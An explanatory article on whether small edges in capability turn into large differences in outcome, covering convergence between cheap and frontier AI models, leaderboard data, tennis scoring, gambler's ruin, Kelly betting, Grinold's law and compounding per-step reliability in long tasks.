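# Whether small edges in capability produce large differences in outcome: trading, research and the market for AI

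## What counts as a small edge, and why does the question arise for AI?

Competitors who differ little in ability can end up with very different rewards. In sprinting, hundredths of a second can separate a gold medal from fourth place. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have looked for the same pattern in financial markets, scientific careers and, more recently, among artificial intelligence (AI) companies. It does not appear everywhere. A trader who forecasts prices slightly better than her rivals may grow rich by trading on such forecasts thousands of times, or may earn nothing once she has paid her trading costs. Repetition, long chains of steps that must all succeed, prizes awarded by rank, and early success that makes later success easier can all enlarge a small advantage. Luck, costs and imitation can wipe it out, and so can a limit on how much business the better competitor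 can take on.

An *absolute edge* is the difference between two competitors' scores on a stated measure. If one trader correctly predicts the direction of a price 51% of the time and another 50%, the absolute edge is one percentage point. A *relative edge* compares the two as a ratio, often of their error rates. A spam filter that misses 2 messages in a thousand makes half as many errors as one that misses 4, although their scores of 99.8% and 99.6% are only 0.2 percentage points apart.

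An *outcome gap* is the difference in what competitors end up with, such as profit, credit or discoveries. If two shops are nearly equal in quality but one gets 80% of the town's business and the other gets 20%, the outcome gap is 60 percentage points. A setting is *winner-take-most* if the first or best competitor gets most of the reward and close rivals get little. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a government contract that goes to whichever AI model performs best on some measure, even if its lead is tiny.

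### Why "small" depends on the scale

Suppose one system answers 99% of questions correctly and another 99.9%. The absolute edge is only 0.9 percentage points, but the relative edge is tenfold, because the first system makes ten mistakes per thousand answers and the second makes one. Which measure is more useful depends on what the user does with the answers. Someone who checks every answer anyway will barely notice the better system, but for someone who wants to leave it running unattended, the drop in errors matters more than almost anything else.

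Engineers sometimes count reliability in "nines": 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. On this scale, the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 90% to 99%, though it is only a tenth as large in percentage points. Percentages also stop at 100, while the number of nines has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One has to review the code every few hours and wants it to be right more often, so she has nothing more to gain once it is right 100% of the time. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate, so he can always benefit from further improvement.

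AI companies now compete at margins small enough for this question to matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.48, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.71. The absolute edge is 0.77 points, but the uncertainty range around each score spans about six, so the two models may not differ at all. If the edge is real, its practical size is still not obvious. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon. At that rate, 0.77 points would mean tasks about 11% longer.

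Percentage differences in such a score are misleading because only differences in points are meaningful. Epoch chose the scale for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 "15% better". If Epoch had placed every score 100 points lower, the same models would be at 30 and 50, and GPT-5 would be 67% better. A constant gap in points also shrinks as a percentage whenever all scores rise. Both problems affect the argument in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, where the economist DeLong cites the investor Paul Kedrosky's calculation that the best model's premium over the 90th-percentile model on the index has fallen from 26% to 6%. DeLong infers that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. Some of the narrowing is probably real, and Kedrosky's remark that early leaders could score almost fifty points above the mean is more reliable because it uses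 a difference in points.

### The "Meek Models" argument

Whether gaps between AI models close affects how widely advanced capabilities spread. In a set of slides titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson describes two possible outcomes. If only big models have advanced capabilities, a few companies or countries hold something like a natural monopoly. If small models have them too, the technology spreads widely, including to poorer countries and cybercriminals. In a paper of the same name, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued for the second outcome, saying that diminishing returns to computing power will make the capabilities of cheap and expensive models converge, even if the richest developers keep increasing their spending exponentially.

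Their yardstick is *loss*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lower is better. For models that use their computing power optimally, they take the relation to be

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The constant 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing removes, because human text is never fully predictable. The first term is the excess over that floor, and it falls slowly: ten times the computing power removes about 30% of whatever excess remains, and halving it takes nearly ninety times the power. Early on, 30% of the excess is a lot. Near the floor it is almost nothing.

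Gundlach and colleagues then set two developers side by side. Both start with a $1,000 training budget, which buys about 10^20 operations. Hardware improves for both by a factor of 1.4 a year. Better training methods multiply the effect of each operation by 2.8 a year, again for both. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 for ever, so its effective computing power grows 3.9-fold a year on shared progress alone. The leader also raises its investment 3.57-fold a year, and its effective computing power grows about 14-fold. The gap in loss after t years is therefore

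gap(t) = 1070 · [(3.92^t · C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t · C₀)^(−0.155)], with C₀ = 10^20.

Putting numbers into the formula gives the following path.

| Years from start | Leader's budget | Excess loss, $1,000 model | Excess loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
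| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

The gap widens for a little over three years and then narrows. At its widest, the cheaper model typically assigns the actual next token about 82% of the probability the leader assigns it. After ten years the figure is 92%, although the leader by then outspends its rival by more than 300,000 to one. The leader's budget in the last row is about a year's output of the whole world economy, so growth in its spending must slow before then. Slower growth would not help the leader, since Gundlach and colleagues also ran the model with investment growth slowing or stopping after five years and found the loss gap little changed.

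The timing of the peak depends on the exponent but not on the starting budget. With an older estimate of 0.057 in place of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years. Such changes alter the dates without changing the direction of the argument.

Convergence is even faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year. Under the scaling law, a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times the training computation, so a user with a modest budget can soon run the best model available, which closes the gap. This presumes that the owner of the best model lets others run it. The paper's limited market data suggest convergence among models with similar running prices but support no clear conclusion about models of similar size.

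Buyers care about a model's usefulness rather than its loss, and the paper relates the two in two ways. The first uses MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores on it follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the leader's advantage is small at first, then large, then small again as both models approach the top of the test. The second is how much text an ideal observer would have to see to decide, with 5% error, which of two models predicts it better. That amount is about 2.65 divided by the loss gap, or about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 220 after twenty years. The models become harder to tell apart, though 220 tokens is still less than a page. However, an ideal observer is much better than a customer at telling models apart, and neither number measures how much money the difference is worth.

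### What the model assumes, and the exception for competition

The most important assumption is that both models learn the same fixed thing, the distribution of human text. This fixed target creates the floor, which lets the slower developer catch up. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result holds once AI systems learn from data they generate themselves or by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. Such systems can learn skills that are not in the text, and two developers may then no longer be approaching the same floor.

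A small difference in average loss on text can also hide a large difference in ability. Few tokens in a large body of text concern elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. Two models with almost the same average loss may therefore differ in whether they can add.

The argument also assumes that everyone shares in progress. But a leading company may keep its best training methods or data secret, which lowers the follower's growth rate. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of the original paper's authors, accept that this could slow the catching up considerably, but maintain that the long-run result holds as long as shared progress does not stop altogether.

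The 2025 paper names competition as an exception to its own conclusion. An agent that is trying to win will look for situations its opponent handles badly, and small differences in performance can have a large effect on who wins, which the paper compares to track running. It also cites work on board games in which a player with exponentially growing computing power might keep increasing its lead, at least until both sides approach perfect play. The exception takes up only a few sentences of the paper, but it applies widely, because trading, bargaining, litigation, cyberattack and the sale of AI models are all contests in which one side gains partly from another's loss.

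The follow-up paper by Fogelson and colleagues partly explains when the exception applies. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap on it eventually closes even as the developers' budgets diverge exponentially, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure that has a ceiling and never falls as computing power grows is meek, because both developers end up close to the ceiling. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power (given some regularity in how it grows), and hardly anything people care about grows that slowly. The threshold follows from how the two budgets grow. At 2025 growth rates, the logarithm of the leader's effective computing power rises 1.93 times as fast as the follower's. Taking a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap on a measure that grows exactly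 at the threshold never closes.

The paper's most telling example uses a single trend, METR's time horizon, which doubles every seven months. A meek developer starts level with the frontier at GPT-4's release in March 2023, then moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. The paper's published constants imply that after five years the frontier model succeeds on 96% of hour-long tasks and the meek one on 69%. After ten years the figures are almost 100% and 97%. Between year five and year ten, however, the gap in time horizon grows from about 35 hours of human work to about 14,000. The paper notes that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts. METR's trend may well not run that long. But the example does show that the gap between two models can shrink when measured by success on hour-long tasks while it grows rapidly when measured by time horizon.

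Rewards based on rank fit neither class. If a contract goes to the best model and the same model is always ahead, that model wins every time, even when its lead has become too small to matter for any other purpose. When chance affects which model ranks first, the follower sometimes wins, and the size of the lead matters again.

### Two questions left open

The first question is whether capabilities converge. According to theory, this depends on the measure, on how much of their progress developers share and on whether they are still learning the same thing. The second question is whether outcomes converge when capabilities do. DeLong infers directly that they do when he reads a shrinking premium on an index as the end of winner-take-all. The contract example shows why that inference needs a separate argument.

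Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied LM Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and over the 50th-ranked by 66%. More models entered the ranking during this period, which by itself brings the 10th place closer to the top, but the number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. Arena ratings have no fixed ceiling, so the margins didn't shrink because models reached a maximum score, but they would also shrink if voters could no longer tell two good answers apart.

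Usage spread out over roughly the same period. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers (a count that gives more weight to those with larger shares) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 rating points of the leader still took 70% of the traffic that Raman and colleagues could match to a rating. Gaps in capability and in usage seem to have narrowed together, though Raman and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. OpenRouter also carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and software, rather than the customer, chose the model for some of it.

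## How do small advantages add up over many repeated contests?

Repetition is the simplest way for a small edge to produce a large gap in outcomes, because it works even when rewards don't depend on rank and early success doesn't make later success more likely. Gamblers, tennis players and fund managers all depend on it, and the arithmetic is nearly the same for each.

### Winning a majority of rounds

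Suppose a player has a 51% chance of winning each round of a game, her opponent has a 49% chance, and the result of one round has no effect on the next. Her expected lead grows by 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 rounds each time they play, so after n rounds it is 0.02n.

Luck accumulates too, but more slowly, because lucky and unlucky rounds partly cancel. Its usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a result and the average. When rounds are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. Each round moves the lead up or down by one, so its variance is almost exactly 1. After n rounds the variance is about n, and the standard deviation is about √n. The expected lead divided by this standard deviation is 0.02√n, which determines how likely she is to finish ahead.

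| Rounds | Expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that the better player wins most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 2 | 10 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 20 | 32 | 74% |
| 10,001 | 200 | 100 | 98% |

If the stronger player wins 51% of rounds, the expected lead after 101 rounds is only a fifth of the standard deviation, and the weaker player still comes out ahead 42% of the time. After 10,001 rounds the expected lead is twice the standard deviation, and the weaker player comes out ahead only about 2% of the time. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number, so a player with half the edge needs four times as many rounds to be equally sure of winning. A player who wins 52% of rounds needs only about 2,500 to have a 98% chance of finishing ahead.

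### Tennis: 54% of points, 82% of matches

The tennis player Roger Federer told graduating students at Dartmouth that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points (Dartmouth College, *Roger Federer Holds Court at Dartmouth Commencement*, 2024). His official match record is slightly better, at 1,251 wins, or 82%.

A tennis match consists of contests inside other contests. Players win points to win a game, games to win a set, and two or three sets to win the match. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *Game, Set, Match*, give the formula for the first step. A game goes to the first player with at least four points and a lead of two. If a player wins each point with probability p = 0.54 and loses it with probability q = 0.46, regardless of who serves, there are two ways to win the game:

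- She wins four points before her opponent has three. The probability is p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q²) = 42.1%, where 1, 4 and 10 count the orders in which the points can fall.
- Both players reach three points, with probability 20p³q³ = 30.7%, and she is then the first to lead by two. Her chance of that is p²/(p² + q²) = 57.9%.

A tennis player with a 54% chance of winning each point has a 42.1% chance of winning a game before deuce. The game reaches deuce 30.7% of the time, and the player wins 57.9% of those games. The player therefore wins 0.421 + 0.307 × 0.579, or about 60%, of all games. The same kind of calculation gives 76% of sets, 86% of best-of-three matches and 91% of best-of-five matches.

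Martín, Martínez and Buldú (2026), in *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis*, found that a small advantage on each point grows over a match almost entirely because many points are played, rather than because points are nested in games and sets. Their argument starts with a plain contest in which the players play N points and whoever wins more of them wins. If one player's chance on each point rises from 50% by a small amount d, she wins about Nd points she would otherwise have lost. Each of those points changes the result only if the other points split evenly, which happens with probability of about √(2/(πN)). Her chance of winning the contest therefore rises by about the product of the two, d√(2N/π).

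For 101 rounds and d = 0.01 this comes to 8 percentage points, which is the step from 50% to 58% in the table above. (The formula holds only for small advantages. For 10,001 rounds it would give a probability above 100%.) Martín and colleagues compared it with exact calculations for six scoring formats in four sports and found that it was never more than 5% out. Four of the formats show the pattern:

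| Format | Average points in an even match | Matches won with 52% of points | Matches won with 54% of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table tennis, best of five | 78 | 64% | 77% |
| Badminton | 93 | 65% | 79% |
| Tennis, best of three | 165 | 71% | 86% |
| Tennis, best of five | 272 | 75% | 91% |

A simple majority of 165 points would give a 54% player about 85% of matches, against 86% under the actual rules of tennis.

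Federer won only 82% of his matches, rather than the 86% to 91% the calculation gives, mainly because his 54% share of points is an average over opponents of very different strength. A player who wins 50% of points against half of her opponents and 58% against the other half will win half of her matches against the first group and 98% against the second, or 74% overall. A steady 54% would give her 86%. A larger advantage adds little once she is already very likely to win the match. When Martín and colleagues calculated Federer's expected result in each match from his share of the points in that match, they got an overall win rate of 82.9%, close to the 81.7% he achieved in the 1,437 matches with statistics. The remaining difference comes from close matches, of which he lost slightly more than his share of points would suggest. This difference is no longer statistically significant once the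 calculation allows for the serve and for the number of players tested.

The timing of points can also matter more than their number. *Making Tennis Fairer* (Brams, Kilgour and Seven, 2025) points out that the games, the sets and the match may have different winners. In about 4.7% of men's professional matches between 1991 and 2025, the winner won fewer points than the loser. Fabio Fognini won 51.2% of his 774 matches with only 49.4% of the points. He tended to win close sets and lose others badly, and losing a set badly does no more harm to the match result than losing it narrowly. Such careers are rare. Among the 328 players with at least 200 matches, the share of points won and the share of matches won had a correlation of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

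### Playing until one side has everything

A tennis match ends when someone wins the required number of sets. In the gambler's ruin problem, two players bet one unit at a time until one of them has all the money. *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) derives each player's chances by looking at a single bet.

Let N be the total amount of money on the table, and let P(i) be the probability that a player who now holds i units ends up with all of it. She wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. After the next bet she holds either i + 1 or i − 1 units, so

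P(i) = p · P(i + 1) + q · P(i − 1).

Since p + q = 1, this rearranges to

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) · [P(i) − P(i − 1)].

Each additional unit of capital therefore improves her chances by q/p times as much as the unit before it. A player with no money has already lost, so P(0) = 0, and a player with all of it has already won, so P(N) = 1. Adding up the steps between these two values gives

P(i) = [1 − (q/p)^i] / [1 − (q/p)^N].

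Suppose two players start with 50 units each and bet one unit at a time until one has nothing left, and the favourite has a 51% chance of winning each bet. The favourite's chance of losing a bet divided by its chance of winning, q/p, is about 0.961, and the 50th power of that ratio is 0.135. The favourite therefore takes everything about 88% of the time. The contest lasts about 1,900 bets on average, which is long enough for such a small advantage to have a large effect.

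Larger bets shorten the contest and help the weaker player, who should therefore prefer a few large bets to many small ones. If the same two players bet five units at a time, each has only ten bets' worth of money, and the favourite's chance of winning the contest drops to 60%.

The formula also shows how much capital matters. A 51% player who starts with 10 units against an opponent's 90 wins everything only 34% of the time. That is much better than the 10% she would have in a fair game, but she will still probably go broke, even though every bet is in her favour. Against an opponent with unlimited money she can never win outright, and the probability that she never goes broke is 1 − (q/p)^i, or 33% with 10 units and 86% with 50. The University of Leeds' *Gambler's ruin* shows that a player without an edge is certain to go broke eventually against an unlimited bank, even if the game is exactly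 fair.

### Kelly betting: reinvesting the winnings

In gambler's ruin, the player bets the same amount however rich or poor she becomes. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked what happens if she bets a fraction of her current money instead. His gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before other people know them, but noise on the wire sometimes makes them wrong. She can still bet at even money, so she wins the amount of her stake if she is right and loses her stake if she is wrong.

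If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his money each time, every win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and every loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, his starting wealth V₀ has become

V = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Over many bets the share of wins settles near p, and the logarithm of his wealth grows per bet by

g(f) = p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f).

The stake that makes this as large as possible is f = 2p − 1, which for a 51% bettor is 2% of current wealth. When the stake is small, the growth rate is close to

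g(f) ≈ (2p − 1)f − f²/2.

The first term is the average profit from the edge. The second is the growth lost to fluctuation, since a 2% loss followed by a 2% gain leaves a bettor slightly poorer than before. Substituting f = 2p − 1 gives a maximum growth rate of about 2(p − 0.5)² per bet.

Because this formula squares the bettor's edge, a small difference in skill produces a large difference in wealth over many bets. At 51% accuracy, the growth rate is 0.0002 per bet. Over 10,000 bets that adds up to 2, so median wealth grows by a factor of e², or about 7. At 52%, the rate is four times as high and the total is 8, so median wealth grows by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. The median bettor at 52% therefore ends up about 400 times as rich as the median bettor at 51% who started with the same amount.

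Most of that gap comes from reinvestment. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Over 10,000 such bets, a 51% bettor gains $200 on average and a 52% bettor gains $400, so doubling the edge only doubles the profit. Kelly wrote that being able to reinvest profits and control the size of bets was essential to his theory. A business that cannot reinvest its earnings at the same rate of return is closer to the gambler limited to one dollar a week.

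Even with ideal stakes, luck remains important. After 10,000 bets with a 51% chance of winning each, the natural logarithm of wealth, measured as a multiple of the starting amount, has a mean and standard deviation of 2. About one bettor in six still has less money than she started with, and about one in six has more than 50 times as much.

A bettor who wins 51% of even-money bets can maximise *average* wealth by staking everything each time, and that average grows by 2% per bet. After ten bets it is 22% above the starting amount, but the bettor has a 0.1% chance of having 1,024 times the original money and a 99.9% chance of having nothing. Kelly showed that in an endless game, a bettor who always stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their money, where p is the chance of winning each bet, will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and will stay ahead.

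### Grinold's law and breadth

Fund managers have their own version of this arithmetic. In 1989 Richard Grinold proposed what he called the fundamental law of active management, which Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states as

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth.

The *information ratio* is a fund's average return above its benchmark, such as a stock index, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. It measures the manager's advantage relative to luck. The *information coefficient* measures skill as the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the outcomes. *Breadth* is the number of independent bets in a period, usually a year.

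If a market is equally likely to go up or down, a manager who predicts the direction correctly with probability p has an information coefficient of 2p − 1. A manager who is right 51% of the time therefore has a coefficient of 0.02, which looks negligible.

| Information coefficient | Independent bets a year | Information ratio | Chance of beating the benchmark in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.2 | 58% |
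| 0.02 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 1.0 | 84% |

The first and third rows repeat the game of 51% rounds, because the law is the same square-root calculation in financial terms. The second and fourth rows show the trade-off that interests fund managers, which is that a forecaster can match one who is five times as skilled by finding 25 times as many independent bets.

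Grinold's law also connects with Kelly's result through the information ratio. A manager who stakes the ideal amount on every bet increases the natural logarithm of her wealth over the year by about half the square of her information ratio. With a ratio of 2, the logarithm again grows by about 2, which multiplies her wealth by about 7.

Restrictions keep real funds from acting fully on their forecasts. Many may not bet on falling prices, for example, so they cannot make full use of a forecast that a price will fall. The CFA Institute, which trains and certifies investment analysts, teaches a version of the law that adds a transfer coefficient, which measures how fully a manager can turn forecasts into positions. A coefficient of 0.5 halves the information ratio, and the manager would need four times the breadth to make up for it.

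### When bets are not independent

The word "independent" carries most of the weight in these calculations. A manager who buys 500 bank shares because she expects interest rates to rise has made something closer to one bet than 500. In a technical appendix to its material on the law, the CFA Institute measures breadth by adding up all the entries of the inverse of the correlation matrix (the table of correlations between every pair of bets). If n bets all have the same correlation r with one another, this sum comes to

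breadth = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With a correlation of 0.01 between any two bets, 10,000 bets have a breadth of 99. The information ratio of the 51% forecaster falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and her chance of a good year falls from 98% to 58%. Making more bets would barely help, since breadth can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 100. She could also easily overlook such a weak correlation when examining her bets in pairs. In a real portfolio the correlations differ from pair to pair, and according to Menchero, earlier versions of the law gave no way to determine breadth in such cases.

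Skill that varies over time has a similar effect. A method that works well in some months and badly in others tends to go wrong on all its bets together. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes estimating the information ratio as the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation over time, which leaves out breadth. A formula in *The generalized fundamental law of active management*, published by an investment firm, includes both breadth and the variation in skill. Suppose the coefficient averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04 over time. With 100 bets per period the information ratio is 0.19, close to the 0.20 that Grinold's law gives. With 10,000 bets it is 0.49 instead of 2.0, and more bets can never raise it above 0.5. Adding bets helps at first, but after that the manager gains more from making her skill steadier.

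### When each bet has a cost

A bettor who wins 51% of her even-money bets makes an average profit of two cents per dollar staked. If every bet also carries a fee of three cents per dollar, she loses one cent per dollar on average, even though she still predicts better than chance, and the more bets she makes, the more likely she is to lose money overall. After 10,000 one-dollar bets, her average loss is $100, with a standard deviation of about $100, so she has an 84% chance of having lost money.

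If a bettor reinvests, a fee smaller than her edge cuts her growth rate by a larger fraction than it cuts her profit per bet. A fee of one cent per dollar takes half of her profit per bet. Growth depends on the square of the edge, so the same fee removes three quarters of the growth rate, and 10,000 bets at the new best stake multiply her typical wealth by 1.6 instead of 7. Kelly treated costs as the share of the betting pool that a racetrack keeps. If the chance of winning multiplied by the payout (including the returned stake) is below 1 for every outcome, the best policy is to place no bets. With a 51% chance of winning, a one-dollar bet is worth making only if a win returns more than $1.96, compared with the $2 it returns at even money.

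### When the bettor misjudges the edge

Kelly's rule requires the bettor to know her probability of winning, but in practice she has to estimate it. If she overestimates it, she stakes too much. Under the approximate growth formula, her typical wealth stops growing when she stakes twice the ideal fraction and shrinks if she stakes more, even though every bet is in her favour. The figures below are for a bettor who is right 51% of the time and applies Kelly's rule to her own estimate of that probability.

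| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Typical wealth after 10,000 bets, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 1% | 4.5 |
| 51% | 2% | 7.4 |
| 52% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 53% | 6% | 0.002 |

If she overestimates her accuracy by one percentage point, she loses all of the growth, and if she overestimates it by two, she loses almost all of her money. Underestimating it does much less harm. A bettor who stakes half of the ideal amount keeps three quarters of the growth rate, so it is sensible to bet less than the formula recommends when the edge is uncertain. It usually is, because it takes thousands of trials to tell a 51% forecaster from a 52% one.

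Fund managers face the same problem when they use forecasts to choose position sizes. In *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, Michaud, Esch and Michaud used simulations to argue that many applications of Grinold's law to portfolio design are unreliable and often self-defeating, because they ignore estimation errors and the restrictions under which funds operate. Making more bets doesn't protect a manager who misjudges her edge in the same way each time, because the effects of that error accumulate just as the effects of skill would.

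## How do small differences multiply across the steps of one task?

When one wrong step is enough to make a task fail, the chances of success at the separate steps multiply, so a small edge at each step can produce a large gap in outcome even if the task happens only once. In a long calculation, for example, one wrong step makes the answer wrong, however good the other steps were. By contrast, a player who wins 51% of rounds can lose thousands of them and still finish ahead, because each loss affects only one round.

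### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p (the *per-step reliability*) regardless of what happened before, and a single failed step makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing the task is then p^n.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
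| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

Over 500 steps, a system that is 99.5% reliable per step succeeds about twelve times as often as one that is 99% reliable. The gap between their success rates, however, peaks at 25 percentage points at about 138 steps, then shrinks as both systems come to fail nearly every time. Someone who can make many attempts and keep the successes benefits from the twelvefold ratio, but neither system is dependable enough for someone who needs a single 500-step job done by a deadline.

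Setting p^n equal to one half gives the length of task that a system completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a task with a 50% chance of success can be about 69 steps long at 99% reliability per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, this length is about 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. A tiny absolute gain in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks feasible if it removes a large share of the remaining errors.

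*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that tests made of short questions can understate progress in AI. To keep doubling the length of task a model can manage, a developer must raise per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%. Each gain is half the size of the one before. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well on short tasks while one handles much longer tasks than the other, as in the example by Fogelson and colleagues.

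### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) found that some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a much wider spread than in simple activities such as running a mile. Shockley used multiplication to explain why a few scientists publish far more than their colleagues.

An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, describes Shockley's explanation, in which a researcher must do eight things to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. If a researcher's output is proportional to the product of her chances of doing each, someone who is 50% better at all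 eight produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

The model also accounts for the shape of the distribution of output. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Output therefore follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce a great deal. Shockley found this pattern in the records of research laboratories.

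An advantage of 50% at every hurdle is not a small edge, though. Being 10% better at each of the eight only roughly doubles output, and a fiftyfold difference requires being 63% better at each. A chance of success also can't exceed 100%, so nobody can be 50% better than a colleague who already clears a hurdle more than two thirds of the time. Such all-round researchers would also be rare. One reader of the blog post calculated that if the eight abilities are unrelated, only about 0.4% of people are above average in all of them. Other readers pointed out that the same skewed distribution would arise if early success attracted further resources. Publication counts alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

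### The O-ring theory

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied the same multiplication to whole firms. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. A firm in the model needs n tasks done, with one worker on each. A worker's skill q is the share of the product's maximum value that survives her work on average, so a q of 0.95 may describe someone who ruins one product in twenty or someone who takes 5% off the value of every product. Expected output is

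y = k^a · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B,

where k is capital such as machinery, a measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. A firm cannot make up for a poor worker by hiring two of them for the same task.

The theory predicts that firms will group workers of similar skill. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and four workers are available, two with a skill of 0.9 and two with a skill of 0.6. If one firm hires both of the better workers and another hires the other two, total output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.17. Two mixed firms produce 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 each, or 1.08 in total. Competition for staff leads to the first arrangement. A firm that already has a 0.9 worker gains 0.27 by replacing a 0.6 colleague with a 0.9 one, while a firm with a 0.6 worker gains only 0.18 from the same change, so the better firm can offer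 higher wages.

Grouping makes pay rise steeply with skill. In equilibrium, wages are proportional to q^(n/(1 − a)), where q is skill and n is the number of tasks. With ten tasks and a = 1/3, the exponent is 15, so workers with a skill of 0.99 earn 86% more than workers with a skill of 0.95, despite being only 4% more skilled. Part of the gap comes from capital. Firms give skilled workers more machinery because these workers waste less machine time through mistakes.

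Kremer offered this as one reason why incomes differ so much between countries. He cited a study of early twentieth-century textile mills in which one New England worker did the work of 2.3 German workers or nearly six Indian ones on the same equipment. He also noted that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, as the theory predicts if the best secretaries work with the best bankers. He acknowledged that each of these facts may have other causes. They make the theory plausible but do not measure how strongly skills multiply in any actual firm.

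### Adding numbers, one at a time

AI systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the length of a task while keeping everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In each turn, a model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan, so any failure was in carrying out these simple steps.

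Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this part of the study, where models answered without writing out any reasoning, had a correct total less than half the time. With a constant reliability of 99% per step, it would not have dropped below half until turn 69. The simple formula assumes constant reliability, but reliability fell as the task went on.

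To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models did better with long, correct histories but not with faulty ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering maintained stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

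The study also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, these lengths would imply per-step reliabilities of 99.990% for GPT-5 and 99.948% for Claude 4 Sonnet. An edge of about 0.04 percentage points would then account for a fivefold difference in length. These percentages are only indicative, because reliability may not have been constant and the models did not have to add the numbers in order.

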